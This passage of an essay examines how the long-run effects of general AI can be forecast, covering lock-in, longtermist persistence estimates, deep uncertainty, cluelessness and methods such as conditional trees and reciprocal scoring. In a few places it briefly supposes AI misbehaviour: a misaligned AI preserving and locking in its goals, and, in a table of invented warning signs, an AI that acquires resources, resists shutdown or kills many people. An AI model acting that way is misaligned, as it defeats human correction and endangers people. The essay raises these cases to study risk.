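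Getting an AI to pursue the values reliably depends on alignment, which remains unsolved. But a failure of alignment would not necessarily prevent lock-in, because an AI with the wrong goals would have just as much reason to preserve them. The objection therefore casts more doubt on which goals would last than on whether any would.

Self-protection is harder to judge. An institution that controlled the whole world would have no human rivals, but it would still face discoveries that, by Popper's argument, its planners could not have predicted. A new weapon or disease might defeat it if it refused to change, but if it rewrote its own systems to keep up, it might alter its values by accident. Lock-in would be even less likely with two or three competing powers, unless they agreed to enforce it together.

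The fourth premise is political. Many people would resist a permanent settlement, including some who liked its terms, and those with the power to impose one might prefer to keep their options open. Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century, but in *Weak point in most important century lock in* he lists it among the weakest parts of that case and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". At the time, he could cite only informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing technical argument, but it does not show that anyone will choose lock-in.

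If lock-in happens around 2100, predicting the year 3000 from today is no harder than predicting 2100, but a forecaster would still have to predict which values will win. If ten outcomes look equally likely today, each has a one-in-ten chance of describing the world in 2100 and the same chance of describing it in 3000. Someone in 2101 who could see which values had won might forecast the year 3000 with confidence.

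Lock-in also differs from the traveller's case, in which her route doesn't affect where she ends up. Under lock-in, she would stay forever in the first town she reached, so an election or a laboratory's lead of a few months could affect the next million years. A forecaster can therefore believe both that the far future will be extremely stable and that nobody today can say what it will contain.

### How long a state lasts

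Lock-in is an extreme case of persistence, which Tarsney measures with a single number. He is studying longtermism, the view that the far future should mainly determine what people do now, and he asks how quickly the effects of an action fade. Let r be the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference the action made. For an action that saves civilisation from a catastrophe, a later catastrophe would count, and so would the evolution of another intelligent species that would have replaced humanity anyway. If r is constant, the chance that the difference survives for t years is e^(−rt):

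| Yearly rate (r) | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | less than 0.01% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.0135% | 99% | 87% | 26% |

A state with a 1% chance of ending each year will almost certainly be gone after a thousand years, while one with a 0.1% chance has better than one-in-three odds of surviving. Nobody can measure yearly rates this small for an institution that does not exist yet.

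Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would very slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. To estimate the increase, he assumes that all of humanity's labour over that period could raise the chance by one percentage point. The money buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this estimate is much too pessimistic, and chose it to make the test hard for longtermism.

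Suppose humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, and that its survival is worth 6 billion years of healthy life every year, somewhat less than one per person now alive. A difference that fades at rate r lasts 1/r years on average, so the research is worth

(2 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (6 × 10⁹) / r

years of healthy life. This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 0.0000012% a year, about one cancelling event every 80 million years. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reports how the threshold moves under other assumptions:

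| Assumptions | Research is worth more if r is below |
|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth, cautious estimates | 0.0000012% a year |
| Humanity settles other stars, cautious estimates | 0.0135% a year |
| Humanity stays on Earth, but the money does at least 5,000 times as much good and the future holds 100 times as much value | 0.6% a year |

Settling the stars makes such a difference because the settled region is a sphere, whose volume grows with the cube of time. Tarsney thinks 0.0135% is towards the high end of plausible values for r, so longtermism probably passes that version of the test, though it probably fails the version in the top row.

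Uncertainty about r strengthens the case for longtermism. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. At the average rate of 0.55%, a difference would have only a 0.4% chance of surviving a thousand years. But averaging the survival chances under the two rates gives about 18%, nearly all of it from the possibility that r is 0.1%. The same reasoning can let very unlikely futures dominate the result. In one of Thornley's examples, the research is worth over 100 billion times as much as the health programmes, but only because of a tiny chance that humanity will fill the stars with simulated minds. Many people doubt that anyone should act on estimates that depend on such small probabilities.

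In these terms, the lock-in argument is that general AI could bring r close to zero. Tarsney cautions that removing the known threats to human survival may not make the total risk small, because the threats that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable a hundred years ago.

### Which long-run questions become easier

Some distant predictions are almost certain but useless. In a 2019 draft of the paper, Tarsney predicts that in a billion years the observable universe will contain more than 100 and fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ stars. This is easy to predict for much the same reason that nobody can change it. He can also predict an effect of his own actions. If he shines a laser pointer into the sky, then in a billion years some light will be crossing a distant region of space that would otherwise have been dark, but presumably nobody will care.

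A few questions that people care about also become easier. Today's growth in spending on computing will end, and energy use will stay within physical limits. General AI will probably exist eventually if it is possible and research continues for centuries. Civilisation is unlikely to stay near its present level for a hundred thousand years. If a stable order run by AI has already lasted a long time, it will probably continue for a long time. The support for these claims is theoretical, since Tetlock's scored forecasts stop at 25 years and Tarsney knows of no scorable set of forecasts for more than a century ahead.

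Questions that remain open include who will control general AI, whose values it will serve, how people will share the wealth, and whether people will still exist. Physical limits allow too many outcomes to settle these questions, and Bostrom's conjecture does not cover how people use a technology. Lock-in would make the answers permanent, but expecting lock-in does not let us predict what they will be.

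These constraints mostly work over periods longer than the decades covered by the claim about general AI. In 2050, the world may not yet have reached the outcome they lead to. The exceptions show that Premise 1 is false as a universal rule, but they give little help in predicting the period from about 2035 to 2075, when general AI may be new and its institutions unsettled.

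## Deep uncertainty and whether probabilities still apply

Physical limits and long-run arguments leave open whether general AI will make people better off in 2100 than they would have been without it. A forecaster could still answer "60%", and others could use that figure to argue for or against a law. Philosophers and planners have disagreed for about a century over whether anyone should assign probabilities to the answers to such questions.

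### What counts as deep uncertainty

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as not knowing, or not agreeing on, at least one of three things: the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. The question about 2100 has all three problems. Models of a highly automated economy give very different growth rates, and no past cases show how likely each model is to be right. As for values, suppose that by 2100 people are rich and live to 95, but AI systems make most of the decisions that governments make now. Two people could accept all of this and still disagree about whether people are better off. A shorter definition in RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* leaves out values, so it would not count that disagreement as deep uncertainty.

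Deep uncertainty is easy to confuse with some other situations:

| Situation | What people know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The probabilities | Drawing a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls out of 90 |
| A wide distribution | One well-supported distribution, though a broad one | The cost of a volatile technology in five years |
| Deep uncertainty | Evidence that fits several models with different answers | Whether general AI leaves people better off in 2100 |
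| Plain ignorance | Almost nothing relevant | What a stranger will pull out of a bag next |

Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts can be far off after five years, but their formula gives the likely size of the error. Nobody has a tested formula like this for human welfare in 2100.

The bag example comes from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. The stranger has so far pulled out a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and these items give little basis for guessing what comes next. People know far more than this about AI and earlier technologies, but forecasting is still difficult because the evidence points in several directions.

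### From Knight to Lempert

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, explains Knight's uncertainty as ignorance so deep that the evidence does not justify precise probabilities. Also in 1921, John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of them cannot be ranked (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

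Keynes later wrote that there was "no scientific basis" for calculating the probability of some things, such as the price of copper or the rate of interest 20 years ahead. Investors at the time were trading British government bonds with no end date, so they were in effect betting on interest rates decades ahead. Keynes knew this, but thought people could settle on a price without good grounds for it.

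Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, quote the policy analyst E. S. Quade, who wrote in 1989 that uncertainties with known probabilities were "among the least of our worries". They cite Lempert, Popper and Bankes's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for the term "deep uncertainty". Lempert and colleagues proposed replacing the question "What will the long-term future bring?" with the question of which actions today would serve people's long-term interests. Planners can often answer the second question without assigning a probability to every outcome, for instance by looking for a robust policy.

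### The case for a single number

Bayesians think a rational person's beliefs take the form of probabilities, and that the person updates them as evidence arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces one way of measuring these beliefs, through betting, to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a ticket will pay a forecaster's heirs $100 in 2100 if general AI has left people better off. If she would buy the ticket for anything under $60 and sell it for anything over $60, her probability is 60%.

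People who decline to give a probability still have to act. Suppose a law would lose 3 units of some good for certain, and would save 10 if general AI would otherwise make people worse off. The law is worth passing if the chance of that is above 30%. A minister who weighs only these effects and rejects the law has acted as if the chance were below 30%, even without giving a probability. If the minister then approves another law that makes sense only if the chance is above 50%, the two decisions conflict, but people may not notice unless someone writes the probabilities down.

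Single probabilities are also easier to score than ranges. Under the Brier score, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that no numerical score can fully reward honesty in this way for ranges. This matters for short-term forecasts, which are used to judge which forecasters to trust, but hardly at all for forecasts about 2100, which today's forecasters will not live to see scored.

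But the betting argument proves less than it seems to. The minister's first decision is consistent with a probability of either 5% or 25%. A forecaster who names $60 because someone insisted on a figure may have had no reason to prefer it to $40. The philosopher Mark Kaplan calls the demand for such figures "false precision".

### The case for a range

Suppose the evidence fits many models, which give general AI anywhere from a 10% to an 80% chance of leaving people better off. Defenders of imprecise probabilities would keep the whole range. They represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion.

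A Bayesian would average the models instead. Equal weights on 10% and 80% give 45%, while a three-quarters weight on the optimistic model gives 62.5%. The evidence may not favour either set of weights. An average of 45% also looks the same as a 45% forecast from a weather forecaster with years of checked predictions.

Bayesians can reply that the two figures differ in how easily new evidence would move them. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias, and so treats every bias as equally likely, gives heads a 50% chance. After one toss lands heads, this rises to 67%. If the coin had already landed heads on 50 of 100 tosses, one more head would raise the figure only to 50.5%. A forecaster could therefore say "45%, but I might easily change my mind", which is more informative than "45%" and still involves only one probability.

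Assigning a single probability to each outcome doesn't account for a well-known pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if red is more likely than black, and the second only if black is more likely than red, so no single set of probabilities fits both. If black's probability is instead a range from zero to two-thirds, people may be avoiding the bets whose odds they don't know. Some economists think people suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it, which would explain the choices without ranges.

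Ranges also allow for being undecided between two options, which is different from thinking them equally good. If a government thought slowing AI development and continuing at full speed were equally good, a small tax cut attached to one of them should decide the choice. If it did not know how to compare them, the tax cut would probably make no difference. The second case seems closer to how many people feel about AI policy.

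A range of probabilities can be too wide for evidence to change. Suppose someone sees evidence that is four times as likely if general AI will turn out well. Bayes' rule moves a range of 10% to 80% up to 31% to 94%. But a range of 0% to 100% stays the same however much evidence arrives, because it always includes probabilities so close to 0% or 100% that the evidence barely changes them. To learn from evidence, a person therefore has to exclude some probabilities at the start.

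New evidence can even make a range wider. Suppose an oracle writes the true answer to our question, "yes" or "no", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, then hides which side is which. Before the toss, the probability of heads is 50%. The coin lands showing "yes". It has landed heads only if "yes" is the true answer, so heads now has the same probability as "yes", 10% to 80%. If the coin had shown "no", the probability of heads would have been 20% to 90%. Either way, the forecaster's estimate becomes less precise. Defenders of ranges accept this because how much the result reveals about the coin depends on the answer to the AI question, which the forecaster doesn't know.

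### Two bets and a missed $5

The main objection to ranges concerns choices. Elga imagines someone who hears in advance that she will be offered two bets, one straight after the other. Applied to the question about 2100, they are:

- Bet A: win $15 if general AI does not leave people better off, and lose $10 if it does.
- Bet B: win $15 if general AI leaves people better off, and lose $10 if it does not.

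Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. The table gives the expected gain for three probabilities that general AI leaves people better off:

| Probability | Bet A | Bet B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

Bet A is attractive at any probability below 60% and Bet B at any above 40%, so anyone with a single probability will want at least one of them. Someone with a range of 10% to 80% can't say whether either bet is worth taking. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless another has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. She may therefore refuse A and then refuse B, even though taking both would guarantee her $5.

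She could bet as if her probability were the midpoint, 45%, but she would then value a $100 ticket at exactly $45, which brings back the false precision. She could also choose the option whose worst expected value is highest. Several philosophers, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, noticed that a rule of this kind forbids refusing both bets, and Elga has since conceded this. However, the rule is very pessimistic, since she would be acting as if the least favourable probability were correct.

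A plan would also help, such as taking Bet B if she turns down Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B pays the same whether or not anyone offered her Bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) think that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that a person with a range of probabilities can still choose sensibly.

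The objection is also weaker if she considers the bets together. Taking both is then better than taking neither by $5 on every probability in the range, so the maximality rule forbids refusing both. Suppose a government is considering research on AI safety, which is valuable if AI would otherwise go badly, and spending on AI in hospitals, which is valuable if AI goes well. It may be unable to justify either alone but have a strong case for doing both. This is a good reason to decide on AI policies together, though governments often can't, because the choices come up years apart.

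### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think our ignorance of the far future undermines even ordinary decisions. James Lenman argued in 2000 that if the consequences of an action matter, then all of them matter, including those centuries away. Those distant consequences are probably much larger than the ones we can foresee, and we know nothing about them, so we have almost no idea which actions have the best consequences. Mogensen illustrates this with a story that Johann Kühberger, who later became a priest, saved Adolf Hitler from drowning when both were boys.

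The effects of an action may not die away over time, as Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change when a couple conceives and therefore which child they have. That child's whole life, and the lives of any descendants, are then effects of helping her.

We also can't count on the effects to cancel out. Suppose each effect is worth +1 or −1 at random. After 100 effects the total is on average about 8 away from zero, and after 10,000 it is about 80 away. The benefit of helping one person across a road soon becomes small by comparison.

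Greaves argues that these distant effects cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two possibilities should get equal probabilities, so they add nothing to the expected value of either choice. Greaves calls cases like this "simple".

This relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Careless use of the principle leads to contradictions. The next book off a shelf is either red or not red, which suggests a probability of one-half for red, but counting ten possible colours instead suggests one-tenth. Greaves thinks some restricted version must be right, since much medical statistics depends on one. Mason's *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*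 (2004) argues that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that practical reasoning is impossible without it.

Other cases are complex, meaning that there are particular reasons to expect one option to have much better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the same of the other option, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving away bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would be good, such as those about innovation, and that it would be bad, such as those about overpopulation. Foreign charity may also weaken the pressure on a government to provide health care itself. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't use a principle of indifference to assume that they cancel out.

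Mogensen combines this with ranges and the maximality rule. He compares a charity that distributes bed nets, saving a young child's life for about $4,500, with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children for about $7,500 each. Most people who want to do the most good would choose the nets. But if the far future matters enormously, the comparison depends mostly on tiny changes in things like the risk of human extinction, and nobody knows whether the nets would raise or lower that risk. Some probability function in a reasonable set will give the wishes a higher expected value, so the rule does not require choosing the nets. Mogensen still suspects that the nets are better, but says he lacks a decision theory that both supports this and takes the uncertainty seriously.

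### Why AI policy looks like a complex case

Greaves says that large government decisions, such as whether to go to war, generally have the structure of a complex case. A law to slow the development of general AI seems to have this structure too. It could give researchers time to solve alignment and institutions time to adapt. But it could also let less careful developers take the lead, or let chips accumulate so that progress is more abrupt when it resumes. It would also delay benefits, such as the fall in deaths from disease that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected from rapid progress.

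These considerations are not symmetric. The risk of losing the lead depends on what other countries do, while the value of extra time depends on whether alignment can be solved with more time, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

Some invented figures show how much depends on the weighing. Let a 2100 in which people are better off be worth 1,000 units more than one in which they are not, and let the slowdown cost 10 units in delayed benefits:

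| | Change in the chance that people are better off | Value of that change | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time matters most | +3 percentage points | +30 | +20 |
| Losing the lead matters most | −2 percentage points | −20 | −30 |

The slowdown is worthwhile only if the right weight on the more favourable model is above 60%. A government might know all the figures in the table and still have no reliable way to tell whether that weight is 50% or 70%.

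### Replies to the worry

One reply is that the government should choose a weight and act on it. Greaves allows that this may be correct. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, describes the problem as having probabilities that change easily, which a Bayesian can accommodate. If the weight is that fragile, gathering more evidence before acting could be very valuable, provided the evidence is available and waiting does little harm.

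It may also be possible to rule out or limit some of the long-run effects. Suppose the slowdown brought an immediate gain of 25 units instead of a loss of 10. It would then be worth +55 on the favourable model and +5 on the other, so the government wouldn't need to know how much weight to give each model. Tarsney's model, in which later events gradually cancel an action's effects, is one way to argue for limits on long-run effects.

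How well this works depends on how far into the future people count. If a good future were worth a billion units instead of 1,000, changing the chance of reaching it by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point would be worth 100 units, which outweighs the 25. Nobody can rule out that a law would have an effect that small. The approach therefore works much better for a government that mainly cares about people alive by 2100 than for a philosopher who wants to include everyone who might ever live.

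The maximality rule may also be too demanding. If 99 members of the committee favour a law and one opposes it, the rule leaves the choice open. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that no sharp line separates the probability functions that belong in the set from those that do not, so a verdict can depend on an arbitrary cutoff. Giving less weight to the least plausible functions would solve this problem, but it partly brings back the weights that ranges were meant to avoid.

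Greaves raises a different doubt by pointing out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, yet most people manage without feeling paralysed. That makes the feeling of cluelessness less worrying, but it doesn't show that they choose well.

### Deeply uncertain or merely hard

Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty* names three sources of deep uncertainty: limits on predicting complex systems, people who see the problem differently, and systems that keep changing. General AI plausibly involves all three. But each is a matter of degree, and disagreement on its own is weak evidence of deep uncertainty. For example, two people may disagree about a coin's odds because only one of them has tossed it a thousand times, and the other should ask for the results.

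Better evidence of deep uncertainty would be that reasonable models fit the past about equally well but give very different answers, and that the data likely to arrive before a decision would not show which model is better. Rosenberg and colleagues' study provides evidence of this kind, because its short-term questions were expected to do little to bring worried people and sceptics together. The answer also seems to depend heavily on which comparison cases are chosen, as Freitas-Groff's starting probabilities of extinction did.

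Unstable answers are harder to interpret. When small changes in wording move a forecast by decades, as they did in Grace and colleagues' survey, the evidence may be too weak to support any number, or the respondents may not have thought about the question for long. Asking people to spend a few weeks on it would help distinguish these explanations, because careless answers should become more stable with more thought.

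A question is probably hard rather than deeply uncertain if forecasters beat a simple baseline on similar questions, or if people who share evidence move towards agreement. Tetlock's specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years with considerable skill, though the question might have seemed hopelessly uncertain in 1988. Nobody could have been sure of their skill until the forecasts came due, so a judgment that a question is deeply uncertain should be open to revision.

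These tests give different results for different parts of the question about 2100. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the worried participants and the sceptics nearly agreed on how likely AI was to surpass people in almost all economically relevant fields by then, but disagreed about how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe. A forecaster could reasonably give a single probability that such AI will arrive and a range of probabilities that it will leave people better off.

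## How forecasters try to reach further ahead

Forecasters get no feedback on a forecast about 2100 for decades, whether it is a single number or a range. They have tried to make up for this by using things they can observe sooner, such as early signs of the outcome or the forecasts of other skilled people. AI systems that forecast well have also made it easy to ask far more questions.

### Early signs of a distant outcome

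Someone who can't say whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 may still have a view about what would happen by 2030 if such a catastrophe were coming. A conditional tree organises such views into a series of forks leading to the distant outcome, each a question that will resolve sooner. At each fork, forecasters estimate how likely a "yes" is and how likely they would consider the distant outcome after a "yes" or a "no". Later forks assume particular answers to earlier ones.

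Bayes' rule shows which questions are worth asking. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance and considers three signs that might appear by 2030. The figures are invented:

| Possible sign | Chance of it if catastrophe is coming | Chance of it if not | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it does not | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI acquires resources and resists shutdown | 40% | 10% | 31% | 6.9% | 5.4 points |
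| An AI passes a famous conversation test | 90% | 85% | 10.5% | 6.9% | 0.9 points |
| An AI kills a million people | 2% | 0.1% | 69% | 9.8% | 0.3 points |

In the first row, the sign has a 13% chance of appearing (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1). If it appears, the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 31% (0.04/0.13). If it does not, the chance falls to 6.9% (0.06/0.87). The average change, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 5.4 percentage points.

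The conversation test is a poor sign because it is almost equally likely either way. A million deaths would change the forecaster's estimate more than anything else in the table, but that will almost certainly not happen by 2030, and its absence would barely change the estimate. The two possible estimates in each row, weighted by how likely each is, also have to average out to the original 10%, so a forecaster who expects to have a higher estimate in 2030 whatever happens should raise it now.

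In *Conditional Trees*, Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would react to it. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites.

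That standard is easy to beat, because people choose popular questions because they are interesting in themselves, not as signs of something else. On a scale where 100% is the most a question could reveal, a well-known bet about whether a machine will pass the Turing test scored 0.27%. The best of the new questions, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, scored 6.34% but does not resolve until 2050. The best new question for 2030 scored 3.55%. As in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, even the best short-term signs would settle little.

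The harder problem is that the 40% and 10% in the table are themselves judgments about a catastrophe nobody has seen. In 2030, researchers can check whether the sign appeared and whether forecasters changed their minds as they said they would, but not whether they were right to do so. A conditional tree is therefore more useful for identifying what to watch for than for making the 2100 forecast more accurate.

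### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts when the true answer isn't available. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report what they find, each person can best predict the others by working hard too.

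But forecasters can also win the prize without doing careful work. Suppose three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A lazy answer is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling suggests 500 million. If all three say zero, they agree perfectly and win the prize. The method needs at least one forecaster whom the others trust to do the careful modelling anyway.

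The main evidence for rewarding forecasters who match a panel of superforecasters comes from questions that resolved within a month. In early June 2021, 1,284 people answered ten questions about quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases on 30 June. One group could win prizes for being close to the truth, a second for being close to the panel's forecasts, and a third by lottery. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both groups beat the third. On a measure that used the whole range of each person's forecast, the group aiming for the truth did slightly better.

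*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, objects that this experiment did not quite test reciprocal scoring. Participants had to match the forecasts of a panel of proven forecasters, and the researchers had promised the panel prizes for accuracy. Those prizes gave the panel a reason to forecast truthfully, which made its forecasts a good target for the participants. For a question about 2100, the panel could be scored only against other people's forecasts, because the outcome would not be known in time.

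Karger and colleagues' second experiment came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change American deaths from COVID-19, with prizes for matching the other team. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Nobody can check most of those estimates, but the forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, and despite the teams' close agreement on the policies, these predictions were far too low. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when the United States reported almost 379,000, and about 110,000 for 2021, when it reported almost 317,000 in the first nine months.

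Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for hiding unusual opinions. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 30% chance but expects the other team to say 5%. To win the prize, she should say 5%. If she cares about the truth as well, but only a quarter as much as about the prize, her best answer is a weighted average:

(1 × 30% + 4 × 5%) / 5 = 10%

Large teams partly solve this problem for facts. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it can assume that the other team knows about it. Team size does not help someone who has read the same articles as everyone else and reached a different conclusion. When the researchers surveyed their COVID-19 forecasters, seven of the 19 who answered said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though usually not by much.

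The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a related measure, asking people to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst 20% put it at 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. One interpretation is that people who understand the other side's arguments end up less worried.

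A more mundane explanation is that people assume others think as they do. Most forecasters in the tournament gave low probabilities, so someone who also gave a low probability would have predicted theirs well without any special insight. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run, which fits this explanation. The explanation doesn't settle which group is right about extinction.

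### A percentage that was not a probability

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misread. In 2025, LEAP gave its members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It asked them what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

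Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it even if it does not. The share she should expect is

(0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 26%

A second expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 26% of the panel to call it rapid because the descriptions are vague. Both experts answer 26%, though the first believes there is a 20% chance of rapid progress and the second believes there is none. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The first expert should say 26% if the penalty is the squared error, but 10%, the share she thinks most likely, if it is the absolute error.

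The Institute corrected the wording in its report and its announcement. It had asked how the panel would vote because votes can be counted in 2030, whereas no official record will show whether progress was "rapid". Its researchers also argued that the error did not much affect the report's main findings. But at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, so nobody knows which question the 23% figure reflects. The critics suggested a simple remedy that seems right, which is to ask people for their own probability and then separately ask how the panel will vote, so that there is something to score.

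### When the condition is a symptom

People who make policy mostly want to know what a policy would do. A conditional forecast looks as if it answers this, but it may not. Suppose governments might pause the development of the most advanced AI, and that they are much more likely to do so if AI has already proved dangerous:

| | AI proves dangerous (20% chance) | AI proves safe (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
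| Chance of a pause | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe with a pause | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe without one | 20% | 1% |

In this example a pause halves the risk in both columns of the table. Yet a forecaster who knows every figure in the table would correctly put the chance of catastrophe at about 7.6% given a pause (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 0.5%) and about 2.8% without one. The chance is higher given a pause because AI has proved dangerous in three-quarters of the futures with a pause, but in fewer than a tenth of those without. A minister who mistook the difference for the effect of the policy would conclude that a pause nearly triples the risk.

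A causal forecast is an estimate of what would happen if someone imposed the pause regardless of what AI turned out to be like. Here, that estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 2.4%, compared with 4.8% if nobody could pause.

The experts in the conditional-trees study may have been weighing both effects. They thought extinction more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems did something such as blocking many people from their money or from voting. A reader asked why, since a scare like that might push governments to act. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. She added that when the Institute asked an overlapping group about AI killing many people or doing great damage, they said such an event would lower their estimate of the risk. The experts seem to have treated the first kind of event mainly as a sign of danger and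 the second mainly as a cause of caution.

To avoid this problem, Karger and colleagues tell forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that nothing else changes at first, so they have no reason to ask what must have gone wrong for it to pass. Alexander describes another approach, which is to add the likely common causes to the condition. In the example, the forecaster would give separate answers for dangerous and safe AI, and the benefit of a pause would appear in both. Ten such factors, each present or absent, produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. This approach works only if the list includes the causes that matter, and for a policy on general AI nobody is sure what they are.

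Forecasting companies already sell both conditional and causal forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use one tool to ask what follows if the world turns out a certain way, and another to ask about the effects of choices they control. Alexander knows of no studies of how well the causal forecasts work.

### How good AI forecasters are

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The best of them, from Cassi AI, was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar sites.

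The human predictions in the comparison are old. The Institute last collected them from superforecasters in 2024 and has since used statistics to extend the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, though they normally forecast and update better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable.

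AI systems may be copying market prices when they forecast. On market questions, ForecastBench gives the systems the current market price, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of results up to August, found that no entrant clearly beat the price it was given, and neither did the superforecasters' median. Copying a good market is sensible for a question about next month, but most questions about 2060 have no comparable price to copy.

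More recently, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament by an average of 1.25 points per question, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. The gap was about 20 points a year earlier and is now small enough to be luck. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. But de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the cups to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

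AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best human forecasters, and much faster. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. But these questions are about things like elections, interest rates and stock prices, and their answers are known within weeks or months. The 297 scored questions in Metaculus' spring tournament all resolved between January and May. These results are no evidence of how well AI can forecast decades ahead, and even over short periods the best AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

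### Replaying history in a game

Nobody can rerun history to see what a different policy would have done, but researchers can reload a saved computer game, change one thing and play on. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in which civilisations compete over centuries. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) sets out the plan. A forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60 and predicts what happens next. For a plain question, the forecaster estimates how likely an event is; for a conditional question, how likely it is in games where something else happens; and for a causal question, how likely it is after the researchers alter the saved game.

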